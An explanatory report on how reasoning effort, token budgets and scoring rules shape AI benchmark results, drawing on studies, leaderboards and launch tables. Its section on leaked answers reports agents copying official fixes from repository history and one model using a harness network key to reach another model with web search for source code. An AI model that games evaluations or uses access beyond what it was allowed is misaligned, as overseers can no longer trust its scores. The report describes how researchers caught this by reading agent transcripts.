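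Limits on a run can therefore affect some effort levels much more than others. A ten-call limit would probably cut off many of Luna's reasoning-off runs but few of its low-effort runs. Spending limits mostly affect higher effort levels. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sun and colleagues followed the benchmark's rule that a run costing more than $5 counts as a failure even if its solution passes. Under that rule, a model loses points at its highest effort level when its correct solutions cost too much.

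### Higher effort and leaked answers

The original SWE-Bench Pro environment had a flaw that made the effect of effort look larger than it was. Each task came with a copy of a software repository whose history could include the official fix. Sol read that fix on 15.9% of the 44 tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. With reasoning off, it solved one task by itself in 15 calls. At xhigh it did the same work, then searched the history and replaced its own solution with the official fix. Both runs passed, but the xhigh run cost about five times as much.

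Sun and colleagues then removed the history, limited network access to approved software sources, and ran all eight models again. These are four of them:

| Model | Original, low | Original, highest | Corrected, low | Corrected, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 77.3% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.6% | 84.1% | 47.7% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% | 79.5% | 56.8% | 50.0% |
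| Kimi K3 | 65.9% | 93.2% | 54.5% | 70.5% |

Sol gained nearly 16 points between low and xhigh effort in the original environment, but nothing once the leak was closed. Luna's gain shrank from 45 points to 9, while Kimi K3 still gained 16. These differences are imprecise because each task is worth 2.3 points. At their highest effort, all eight models scored lower in the corrected environment, and for five of them the drop was too large to attribute to chance. Some of the drop may come from losing access to legitimate information online, because the team cut off that access at the same time as it closed the leak.

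Even after the correction, Sol tried to find answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and on 68.2% at xhigh, but the restrictions blocked these attempts. An agent that works longer has more chances to come across a leak, and Sol also seems to look for one more often at high effort.

Kryukov and colleagues found a more serious case. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash succeeded in 7 of 60 runs at default effort and 22 of 60 at max, which would have put it second in their max-effort ranking. It had no internet access, but the harness held a key for reaching the model over the network. In 22 of its runs at max, DeepSeek used the key to call another company's model, which had web search, and prompted it to find the application's source code. Those runs produced 14 of its 22 successes. After the team moved the key out of reach and tightened the restrictions, DeepSeek succeeded in 7 runs at default and 10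 at max, so the higher effort raised its score from 12% to 17% rather than to 37%.

In both experiments, the researchers found the problem by reading what the agents had done. The scores alone looked like ordinary gains from more reasoning. A large gain at high effort on an agent benchmark is therefore worth checking for leaked answers before anyone treats it as evidence of skill.

### Starting low and retrying

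Since many tasks need little effort, Sun and colleagues tested a policy of starting at the lowest reasoning level and making a fresh attempt at the highest only if the first fails a correctness check. They call this naïve laddering and estimated its results by combining existing runs. On Terminal-Bench, it raised Sol's success rate from 83.0% at the highest effort to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3%, and its cost fell by 30.5%. All eight models succeeded more often on Terminal-Bench with this policy, although four cost more.

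The policy could not have done worse than the highest level on these runs. It succeeds if either attempt succeeds, whereas the score at the highest level comes from one attempt. A fairer comparison gives every policy two attempts, and the team did this with the DeepSWE runs. The results for Sol were:

| First attempt, then retry after a failure | Tasks solved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
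| Low, then low | 59.6% | $1.69 |
| Low, then xhigh | 76.8% | $3.80 |
| Xhigh, then xhigh | 79.9% | $6.04 |

Two attempts at xhigh solved the most tasks. Starting low scored about three points lower but cost more than a third less. The order was the same for the other four models. The middle policy is a reasonable choice for someone who wants good value, while someone looking for the ceiling would use the last one, if the rules allow two attempts.

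Like pass@k, these policies depend on recognising a successful attempt. Sun and colleagues used the benchmark's own marking software to do this, which would give an agent in a real evaluation more information than most rules allow. They also asked the models to pick an effort level from the task description alone, but this did not consistently beat assigning levels at random.

### Flat and falling scores

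FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* reports results on more than 150 web research tasks, such as finding a dataset or checking a fact. GPT-5 fell from 49.6% at low effort to 48.6% at medium and 48.1% at high. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 49.9% at low to 47.9% at high. Claude 4.5 Opus barely changed, and Claude 4.6 Opus rose from 53.1% to 55.0%.

FutureSearch suggests that models on high effort second-guess good early findings and chase marginal sources, and that finding information is harder in research tasks than reasoning about it. This is plausible, but the company did not test it, and the changes are small. It calls GPT-5's loss a "3-point" penalty, but its own figures show a drop of 1.5 points, which is 3% of the original score. It reports no error bars. A single score near 50% on 150 tasks could have a standard error of up to 4 points. Using the same tasks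 at every level makes comparisons more precise, but differences of one or two points may still be due to chance. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that higher effort would have added ten points, as it did in the audit test.

Sun and colleagues cite a similar finding from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where higher effort reduced accuracy in most of the runs.

Effort can matter for one model and not for another on the same task. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had models mark proofs of olympiad problems and compared their pass-or-fail decisions with those of human experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts on 84.0% of 200 proofs at both its default setting and high, even though it used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof at the default and 10,400 at high. Ten decisions changed, five from wrong to right and five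 from right to wrong, and the cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61.

GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, agreed with the experts on 72% of a different sample of 200 proofs at minimal effort and on 84% at its highest effort. By Grayzel's totals, a judge that gave every proof a failing grade without reading it would have agreed with the experts on about 69% of that sample. At minimal effort the model did only about three percentage points better than that, so someone who tested it only at that level would probably have rejected it as a judge. At its highest effort it matched Gemini's agreement rate on the other sample and cost far less.

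Other studies look for tasks where longer reasoning does harm. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), by Gema and colleagues, presents tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer. The term "inverse scaling" comes from earlier work on model size, in which larger models sometimes did worse because they had become better at imitating undesirable patterns or following misleading clues. Because the researchers designed the tasks to produce a decline, the results can't show how common this is on ordinary benchmarks.

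*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that accuracy first rises with the length of the reasoning, then falls as the output becomes unstable and repetitive. It also reviews cases where a model reached the right answer, then kept reasoning and switched to a wrong one. Shorter answers were more accurate on average, but this may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions, since models tend to write more on hard questions, which they would get wrong more often at any length.

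Several of these experiments force the model to reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tries to stop. An effort level works differently if the developer has trained the model to use it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. A drop in scores under forced reasoning shows that a model can't make use of unlimited extra text, but it might still do well at its provider's highest effort level.

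*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that whether longer reasoning helps depends heavily on how developers trained the model. Some training methods produce models that stay coherent over long reasoning and benefit from it on hard problems, while others produce models that do better with short reasoning whatever the difficulty. This would help explain why the studies disagree, since many early findings come from older reasoning models.

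### When the best score comes from a lower level

In developers' own results, models sometimes score highest below the top effort level. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance*, Opus 5 scored slightly lower at max than at xhigh on two coding benchmarks, Frontier-Bench v0.1 and the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the Frontier-Bench scores are averages over five attempts per task. It also reports that an older model, Opus 4.8, took over whenever a safety filter blocked Opus 5, so the scores at each level may include some of Opus 4.8's work.

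The Decoder also reports an explanation from Cheng-Yuan Lee, a developer of FrontierCode, a benchmark that penalizes unrequested code changes. On one task, Opus 5 changed a single character at low effort. At xhigh, it made the fix but also rewrote 34 lines of surrounding code. Higher effort can therefore lower a score by leading the model to do extra work that might be welcome elsewhere but that the benchmark counts as an error. FrontierCode is not one of the two benchmarks on which the score fell, so this may not explain those falls.

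*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the AI company Cognition that, for some tasks, limits which files or how many lines a solution may change. A solution that breaks a rule the project's maintainers consider essential scores zero, even if the code works.

Cognition runs each model five times at every effort level and reports the level with the highest average, rather than assuming that the top level is best. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the same practice for the later version. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*, a third-party record of the results, lists Claude Opus 5.5 first in October 2026 with a score of 54.6 at medium effort. Picking the best of several levels introduces some upward bias, but testing only at max effort would have missed the model's best measured score.

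Even a developer can be wrong about which effort level gave its model's best result. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 first stated that the model had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at max effort. Two days later, the company corrected this to high effort.

The score at a model's highest setting is therefore also only a lower bound on what the model can do, and on some benchmarks it is lower than the score at medium or high. A tester who can run only one level has no general rule for choosing it, but the gains for Astra and Luna suggest that low or default effort is a poor choice for finding out what a model can do on long tasks.

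The same amount of reasoning can also give a better result when the tester divides it up. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B about 24,000 thinking tokens for each of 30 AIME problems. It solved 20 problems when it used the tokens in a single run, and 24 when the team split them evenly among three separate attempts and a final call that combined the answers. On the following year's exam, it solved 18 with a single run and 22 with the split. Shortening the single run to 20,000 tokens had mixed effects, with two more problems solved on the first exam and two fewer on the second. A weaker model based on DeepSeek-R1 gained nothing from splitting the tokens on either exam.

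## Experiments that give agents larger token budgets

An agent works on a task through many calls to a model. The effort level affects how much the model does in each call, but a separate limit on the whole task, in tokens, turns, hours or dollars, determines when the agent has to stop. Even a model at max effort can therefore run out of budget halfway through a task it would have finished with a larger one, and its score will then understate what it can do.

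### The limit on the whole task

In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), the model Flash-Next passed 1 of 48 runs on construction tasks with a limit of 115,000 tokens per run. It had used up its budget before writing anything. With a limit of 230,000 tokens, it passed 32 of 62. In four other runs, the instructions still gave the limit as 115,000 but the software enforced 230,000. All four passed, compared with 1 of 8 on the same two tasks under the lower limit, so the improvement came from the extra tokens rather than the number in the instructions.

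Higher effort doesn't always use up a budget faster. *OpenRUA* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra controlling robots and found that raising the effort level increased its median output from 90 to 122 tokens per turn. But the average cost of an attempt fell from $11.80 to $10.00, presumably because Astra needed fewer turns.

Statisticians call a run that stops at a limit censored. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) states formally that a run that reaches the limit shows only that T > C, where T is the number of tokens the agent needs to solve the task and C is the limit. The agent may have been one command away from the solution or might never have found it, and a benchmark marks both cases as failures.

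To find out which case is more common, a tester has to change the token limit and keep the tasks the same. Comparing runs by how many tokens the agents happened to spend isn't enough. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding runs that used more tokens did not succeed more often. For all 27 models in *Beyond Task Success* (2026), failed runs took more rounds on average than successful ones, typically about twice as many. Hard tasks take longer and fail more often, so these patterns would appear even if every agent benefited from a larger budget.

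### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

The broadest experiment of this kind is in AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It tested six models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. Earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity benchmarks brought the total to 12 models. The main experiment kept reasoning effort at high for the GPT models and xhigh for the Claude models, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call.

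Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens on the main benchmarks and 50 or 100 million on the cybersecurity ones, including the history that an agent resends with every call. The team describes these budgets as 10 to 1,000 times typical defaults, although on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro they were less than twice the most generous published limits. In the main experiment, once a model's context passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model, so the run could continue beyond the context window.

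Models could also submit up to 999 answers per run. After each submission, a prompt invited the model to refine its answer or try something different. The software ended the run if the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Each model made five runs per task in which it learned whether each answer was correct, and five in which it saw only "Your answer has been saved".

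These are the average gains from raising the budget, with both kinds of run combined:

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
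| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain by log₁₀(tested budget / usual budget), the number of tenfold increases between the two. The score on Terminal-Bench rose by only 1.3 points, but the budget grew by only about a third, so the gain per tenfold increase is almost as large as on FrontierMath. The 7.3 million tokens correspond to Terminal-Bench's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens instead, and raising the budget to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

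On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread in gains between models was nearly as large as the average gain. The FrontierMath result is also the least precise, because the team used only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. The newer models may also have seen some of the public problems in training.

### How to read a capability curve

A capability curve plots a model's score against the compute it could use. A tester doesn't need separate runs for every point. If a run first reaches a correct answer after 3 million tokens, it counts as a failure at any smaller budget and as a success at any larger one. Averaging over all runs gives

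S(B) = (number of runs that succeed within B tokens) / (number of runs)

so one set of long runs yields the score at every budget up to the limit. Curves made this way can never fall, because a run that has succeeded stays a success even if the agent later replaces a good answer with a bad one. They therefore can't reveal the harm from overlong work that some effort experiments found.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, adds that reading the score at 1 million tokens from a run of 10 million is fair only if the agent would have behaved the same way with the smaller budget. An agent told it has a week may plan differently from one told it has a day. In the power electronics experiments, a notice about the budget helped the agent stop in time. A curve read from long runs can therefore understate what an agent would achieve if told its budget was small.

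The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the budget. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and a model needs 100,000 tokens for the first, 200,000 for the second, 400,000 for the third, and so on. Each doubling of the budget adds one task, or 10 points, so the curve is a straight line. The last task alone takes 51.2 million tokens, slightly more than the other nine together. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found roughly this pattern in real results, with about the same increase in success for every doubling. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, likewise explains the smooth overall line through individual tasks, each of which a model tends to solve within a fairly narrow range of token counts.

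A curve that is still rising at the right-hand edge gives only a lower bound for larger budgets. To decide which curves had flattened, McFadyen and colleagues calculated the slope over the last doubling:

g = [S(B) − S(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

They called growth weak if g was below 1 point per tenfold increase, so the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. This is a strict test for so few runs. Each FrontierMath curve uses 60 runs, so one late success adds 1.7 points and puts the model above that threshold. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, two late successes are enough.

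By this measure, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six models' scores had flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores flattened early, while later models generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, no model's score flattened before the usual 64,000 tokens, but without feedback, five of the six scores flattened before 5 million. Results on SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

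A model's score can also stop rising with more tokens either because the model is stuck or because it has almost finished the test. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI scores by how many of 32 steps a model completes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score leveled off low, probably because the model could get no further, while Claude Mythos Preview's leveled off near the top, where few steps remained.

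### Why the longest tasks fail first

A fixed token budget restricts longer tasks more than shorter ones. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, by any model, and compared its token count with the time a skilled person would need. Token use rose roughly in proportion to that time. Choosing the runs with the fewest tokens makes it less likely that the pattern comes from agents wasting tokens on long tasks.

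AISI describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. If the tokens needed grow as time to that power, a task that takes 60 times as long needs 18 to 60 times as many tokens. AISI's rounder figures, thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour, imply a steeper rise, so they are best taken as orders of magnitude. Individual tasks varied a good deal around the trend.

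A limit of 2.5 million tokens may be far more than an agent needs for a ten-minute task but far too little for a ten-hour one. Failures then concentrate among the longest tasks, as they would if the model lacked the ability. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

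Such budgets are less extravagant than they sound, because long tasks are expensive for people to do too. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising token use. A model may be doing larger tasks at the same fraction of the human cost, or spending a larger fraction of that cost on the same task. Only the second brings AI closer to being too expensive to use. AISI's cybersecurity runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost under $60.

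### Time horizons at different budgets

A small token budget makes a model fail some long tasks it could otherwise complete. This shortens its measured time horizon, the length of task it completes with a given probability. According to METR, Kwa and colleagues set the token limits in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) high enough for success rates to level off.

AISI uses a stricter 80% horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, testers read either figure from the same fitted curve. With the curve given earlier, P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), setting P to 0.8 gives

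t₈₀ = h × 0.25^(1/β)

If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI kept the budget small so that it could compare models over time. Without the limit, recent models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

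By July, AISI had estimated horizons at larger budgets by fitting a curve that allows for censored runs. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the frontier horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The evidence for an increase is strong, but the 14-hour figure is imprecise. It is extrapolated beyond the longest task, which takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

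The budget also affects how fast AI appears to improve. AISI had estimated that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. For models released in the year before July 2026, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Growth 60% faster would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months, and the horizon would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of about 6-fold.

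This happens when newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do. A low limit reduces the score of a new model that could finish long tasks with more tokens, but not the score of an old model that fails them at any budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks that they analysed task by task, solved them more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens on only four. If the newer models had improved mainly by using fewer tokens, a small budget would have favoured them instead.

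The evidence is mixed on whether newer models gain more from each extra token. In McFadyen and colleagues' results, newer models had clearly steeper curves on the cybersecurity tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but not on the other three benchmarks. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, found no consistent trend in the gain per token. It did find that the largest useful budget had grown over time, and that performance eventually levelled off for models from every period. A tester may therefore have to raise the token limit for each new generation, but only up to the point where that generation's performance levels off.

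AISI's estimates use models released up to April 2026, and more capable models have come out since. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had completed a harder simulated network in every finished run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never completed it.

### Repeated answers and the generous referee

Few real users tell a model whether its answer is right and let it try again hundreds of times. A sceptic could say that McFadyen and colleagues measured persistence more than ability. A weak model that keeps guessing until it is told it is right would look strong, and a larger budget would give it more guesses.

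The runs without feedback test this. The acknowledgement was the same for right and wrong answers, so the model had to judge for itself whether to keep going. The table gives the gains in points from a larger budget, and from everything submitted after the first answer:

| Benchmark | Larger budget, no feedback | Larger budget, feedback | Later answers, no feedback | Later answers, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
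| FrontierMath | 11.4 | 11.9 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.3 | 15.5 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| Terminal-Bench | 1.3 | 1.2 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.3 | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 0.1 | 0.5 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

Without feedback, agents kept nearly all the gain from a larger budget on FrontierMath and about half of it on Humanity's Last Exam, so the gain on the second benchmark depended partly on feedback. The team had removed that benchmark's multiple-choice questions, which a persistent agent could have solved by elimination, but knowing that an answer is wrong still helps a model look for another. Feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro.

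The reply is incomplete, though, because the scoring still helped the models. A run without feedback counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later abandoned that answer. When the team scored only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct solution kept it.

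The team reports that its findings about longer runs and separate attempts held under all three scoring rules. In a small pilot, another model recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks by choosing among the answers. Larger budgets therefore help models even without a referee's hints, but on open-ended questions the published scores are higher than those a user who needs one final answer would get.

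The cybersecurity results have no runs without feedback, so this reply doesn't cover the 14-hour horizon. But the objection is weaker there, because the agent in AISI's short tasks has to find a hidden piece of text, and finding it is usually good evidence of success.

### One long run or several short ones

A tester with 10 million tokens can spend them on one run (serial use) or on ten separate runs of 1 million each (parallel use). McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at each benchmark's full budget, counting a task as solved in the second case if any of the ten runs solved it:

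| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

Splitting a token budget across several runs helps only when each run is long enough to solve the task. Ten runs of 500,000 tokens can't replace one run of 5 million if the task takes 3 million. Newer models generally gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten shorter runs than with one long one.

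The HealthBench figure is probably inflated. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers on a scale that runs mostly from 0 to 1, and the differences between its scores and those of two stronger models had a standard deviation of 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they go equally in both directions. That is true of an average, but not when one success in ten is enough. An answer that deserves 0.25 should fail, because the pass mark in this analysis was 0.38. With normally distributed errors of that size, it would pass about 29% of the time, and at least one of ten equally poor answers would pass 97% of the time if the errors were independent. The real errors clustered on particular questions, so the effect must be smaller, but it still favours ten runs over one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same marker almost never passed a wrong answer, so that gain of 19 points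 is much more reliable.

Without an automatic check to identify the successful run, more runs eventually stop helping. METR cites work by Brown and colleagues in which voting and learned scoring methods stopped improving after several hundred attempts, even though the share of problems solved at least once kept rising.

### When a flat curve comes from the test

Some flat curves show only where the agent stopped. Without feedback, 94% of runs on FrontierMath and 98% on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept giving the same answer, and very few used up their budget. A different prompt, or a fresh start without the old conversation, might have led it to a new approach. On Terminal-Bench, 34% of the runs without feedback used up their budget, which fits with scores still rising on that benchmark.

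*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes an extreme case in which agents improving a program for graphics chips repeatedly declared their work optimal and waited, despite prompts to continue. Restarting them didn't help, because each one resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop. The paper also cites a comparison of coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens. One long session improved faster than separate attempts at first, but eventually fell behind them. A tester who saw only the long session could have mistaken the agent's slowing progress for the model's limit.

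A larger budget may also fail to help because of the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on two sets of security problems, with runs limited by cost. On Cybench, a set of offensive challenges, its success rate rose from 76.1% with a $0.80 limit to 86.4% with a $2.10 limit. On questions about security logs, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although it made about 500 more tool calls. Other models scored above 90% on those questions with the lower limit and far fewer calls, so DeepSeek probably needed better searches rather than more of them.

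The flat curve on HealthBench is harder to interpret. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may lack the medical knowledge, the marker may fail to recognise better answers, or the harness may be a poor fit for the task. The models had no tools on that benchmark, so they could not look anything up, however many tokens they had left. A run with a search tool would help separate these explanations. Until someone tries it, the result applies only to models working from memory and scored by that marker.

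## Observation of practice: what developers, leaderboards and papers report

Most people see benchmark scores in launch announcements, on leaderboards or in papers, where someone else has chosen the reasoning setting. Some publishers print the setting beside every score, some explain it in a footnote, and others leave it out.

### Developers' launch tables

OpenAI states under the benchmark tables on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that scores are "the maximum at any effort". This is a sensible way to look for a ceiling, since some models do best below their top effort level. But OpenAI doesn't name the level used for each score. Astra's 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 could come from different levels, so a customer who picks a single level may not get both.

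It is less clear how the rule applies to rivals' models. OpenAI tested the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional. For OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, it used Claude results that the benchmark's developers had reproduced. For most other Claude scores it names neither the source nor the effort level, so readers can't tell whether the 52.6% for Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is also the best of several levels.

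In one test, models must write working attacks for 20 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The table lists 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, Sol's score is an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Using that higher score reduces Astra's lead from 33.5 points to 27.5, which is still large.

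On FrontierCode, which penalizes unrequested code changes, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to avoid unrelated cleanup, unnecessary complexity and excessive test files. OpenAI took the instruction from a similar message in Codex, its coding product, and did not optimize it for the benchmark. The footnote about the instruction appears only on Astra's scores, so the other models apparently ran without it. Astra scored 53.3% on the main set with the instruction, just behind Opus 5 at 53.4%. If the instruction helped, Astra would have been further behind without it.

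Google DeepMind compares Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon with three rival models on 17 benchmarks. A notes column lists details such as the task subset or unit of measurement, but it doesn't give the thinking level, token limit or number of attempts for any of the five models.

Google has disclosed more about other models. Its *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3.5 Flash specifies default sampling settings and, for smaller benchmarks, an average over several trials. It takes most rivals' figures from the companies that made them. "Sampling settings" usually means the temperature and similar numbers, so it's unclear which thinking level Google used. For Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's *Model Evaluation* uses results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 at the maximum reasoning setting where their developers reported them, and the best available reasoning results otherwise.

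Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 also applies a general rule. Unless the card notes otherwise, scores are averaged over five trials with adaptive thinking at max effort and default sampling, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary. Anthropic took competitors' figures from the competitors' own publications. On FrontierCode Diamond, a set of hard coding tasks, Fable's score rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at max. GPT-5.5 stayed at 5% to 6% at every level, so a mismatch in effort can't explain Fable's lead over it there.

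Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* gives the clearest account of how rivals were treated. Meta compared its model at the highest effort with Gemini 3.1 Pro at high, GPT-5.4 at xhigh, Claude Opus 4.6 at max and the reasoning version of Grok 4.2. When it had both a rival's published score and its own reproduction, it reported the one that favoured the rival. For coding and agent benchmarks, it relied on published scores and ran its own tests only to fill gaps. Those published scores reflect the token limits and harnesses the other developers used.

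A score at max effort can describe a setting that few customers will use. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Anthropic's advice to run most tasks on Opus 5.5 at medium effort, and to consider a bigger model before raising effort to max.

### The same model in two companies' tables

Comparing OpenAI's table with Google DeepMind's shows what happens to a score when another company reprints or repeats it:

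| Benchmark | Model | OpenAI's table | Google DeepMind's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| ExploitGym | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 59.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 52.0% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 64.6% | 63.3% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | 43.3% |
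| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 (version 4.1.1) | 57 (version 5.0) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 (version 4.1.1) | 49 (version 5.0) |

The first two rows match exactly, so Google DeepMind probably reprinted OpenAI's figures. OpenAI says in a footnote that it ran ExploitGym, a test of writing software attacks, without the usual six-hour limit, and that its models are fast enough for this to matter little. Google DeepMind's table lists Astra's 42.4% beside Gemini 4 Carbon's 54.8% but doesn't mention that the time limit was lifted for Astra.

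Google DeepMind marks its Terminal-Bench figures "AA", presumably for the testing company Artificial Analysis. Astra's results on the science tasks are nearly the same in both tables, but Fable 5.1's differ by more than nine points. Artificial Analysis attempts each of the 70 tasks three times, so chance alone would not usually produce a gap that large. Effort level, harness and the treatment of refusals could all have contributed, but neither table has enough detail to show which did.

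The scores in the last two rows changed largely because Artificial Analysis changed the benchmarks in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average, between versions. Fable 5.1 lost almost 17 points and went from leading Astra to trailing it. A reader who ignored the version numbers could easily attribute the change to the reasoning setting.

### Leaderboards that label the setting

Artificial Analysis gives each reasoning setting of a model its own entry and puts the setting in the name. When Claude Fable 5.1 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it scored 65 on the September version of the index at xhigh effort, at $2.72 per task. At max effort it cost $3.76 per task. OpenAI's table gives the model 65.7, which is probably the max result. If so, spending 38% more added about one point at most. Someone who saw only the max entry would not know that the model could score nearly as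 high for less money.

The labels also show when two models ran at different levels. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon at high effort ties with Astra at max, at 53. Both are the provider's top level, since Argon has nothing above high. Argon wrote an average of 62,000 output tokens per task at high, more than twice Astra's 27,000 at max. Argon still cost less, at $1.99 per task against $3.26, because Google was charging half its normal token price as a launch offer.

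Benchmark entries with reasoning off can also differ from the others in temperature and output limit. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis runs models without reasoning at temperature 0 and those with reasoning at 0.6, unless the developer recommends something else. It limits the first group to 16,384 output tokens and gives the second the largest output that the developer allows. The methodology also says that all models are tested under "identical conditions", including temperature, but this is true only within each group.

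These choices are reasonable for a leaderboard, since a reasoning model limited to 16,384 tokens would often run out of tokens before answering. But the difference between a model's two entries combines the effects of the thinking phase, the temperature and the token limit. The limit could matter a lot for models that reason at length in the visible answer.

Artificial Analysis ranks models without reasoning only against each other, but ranks reasoning models against both kinds, according to its page *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*. A model with reasoning off can therefore be "above average" in its own class and well below the average for all models.

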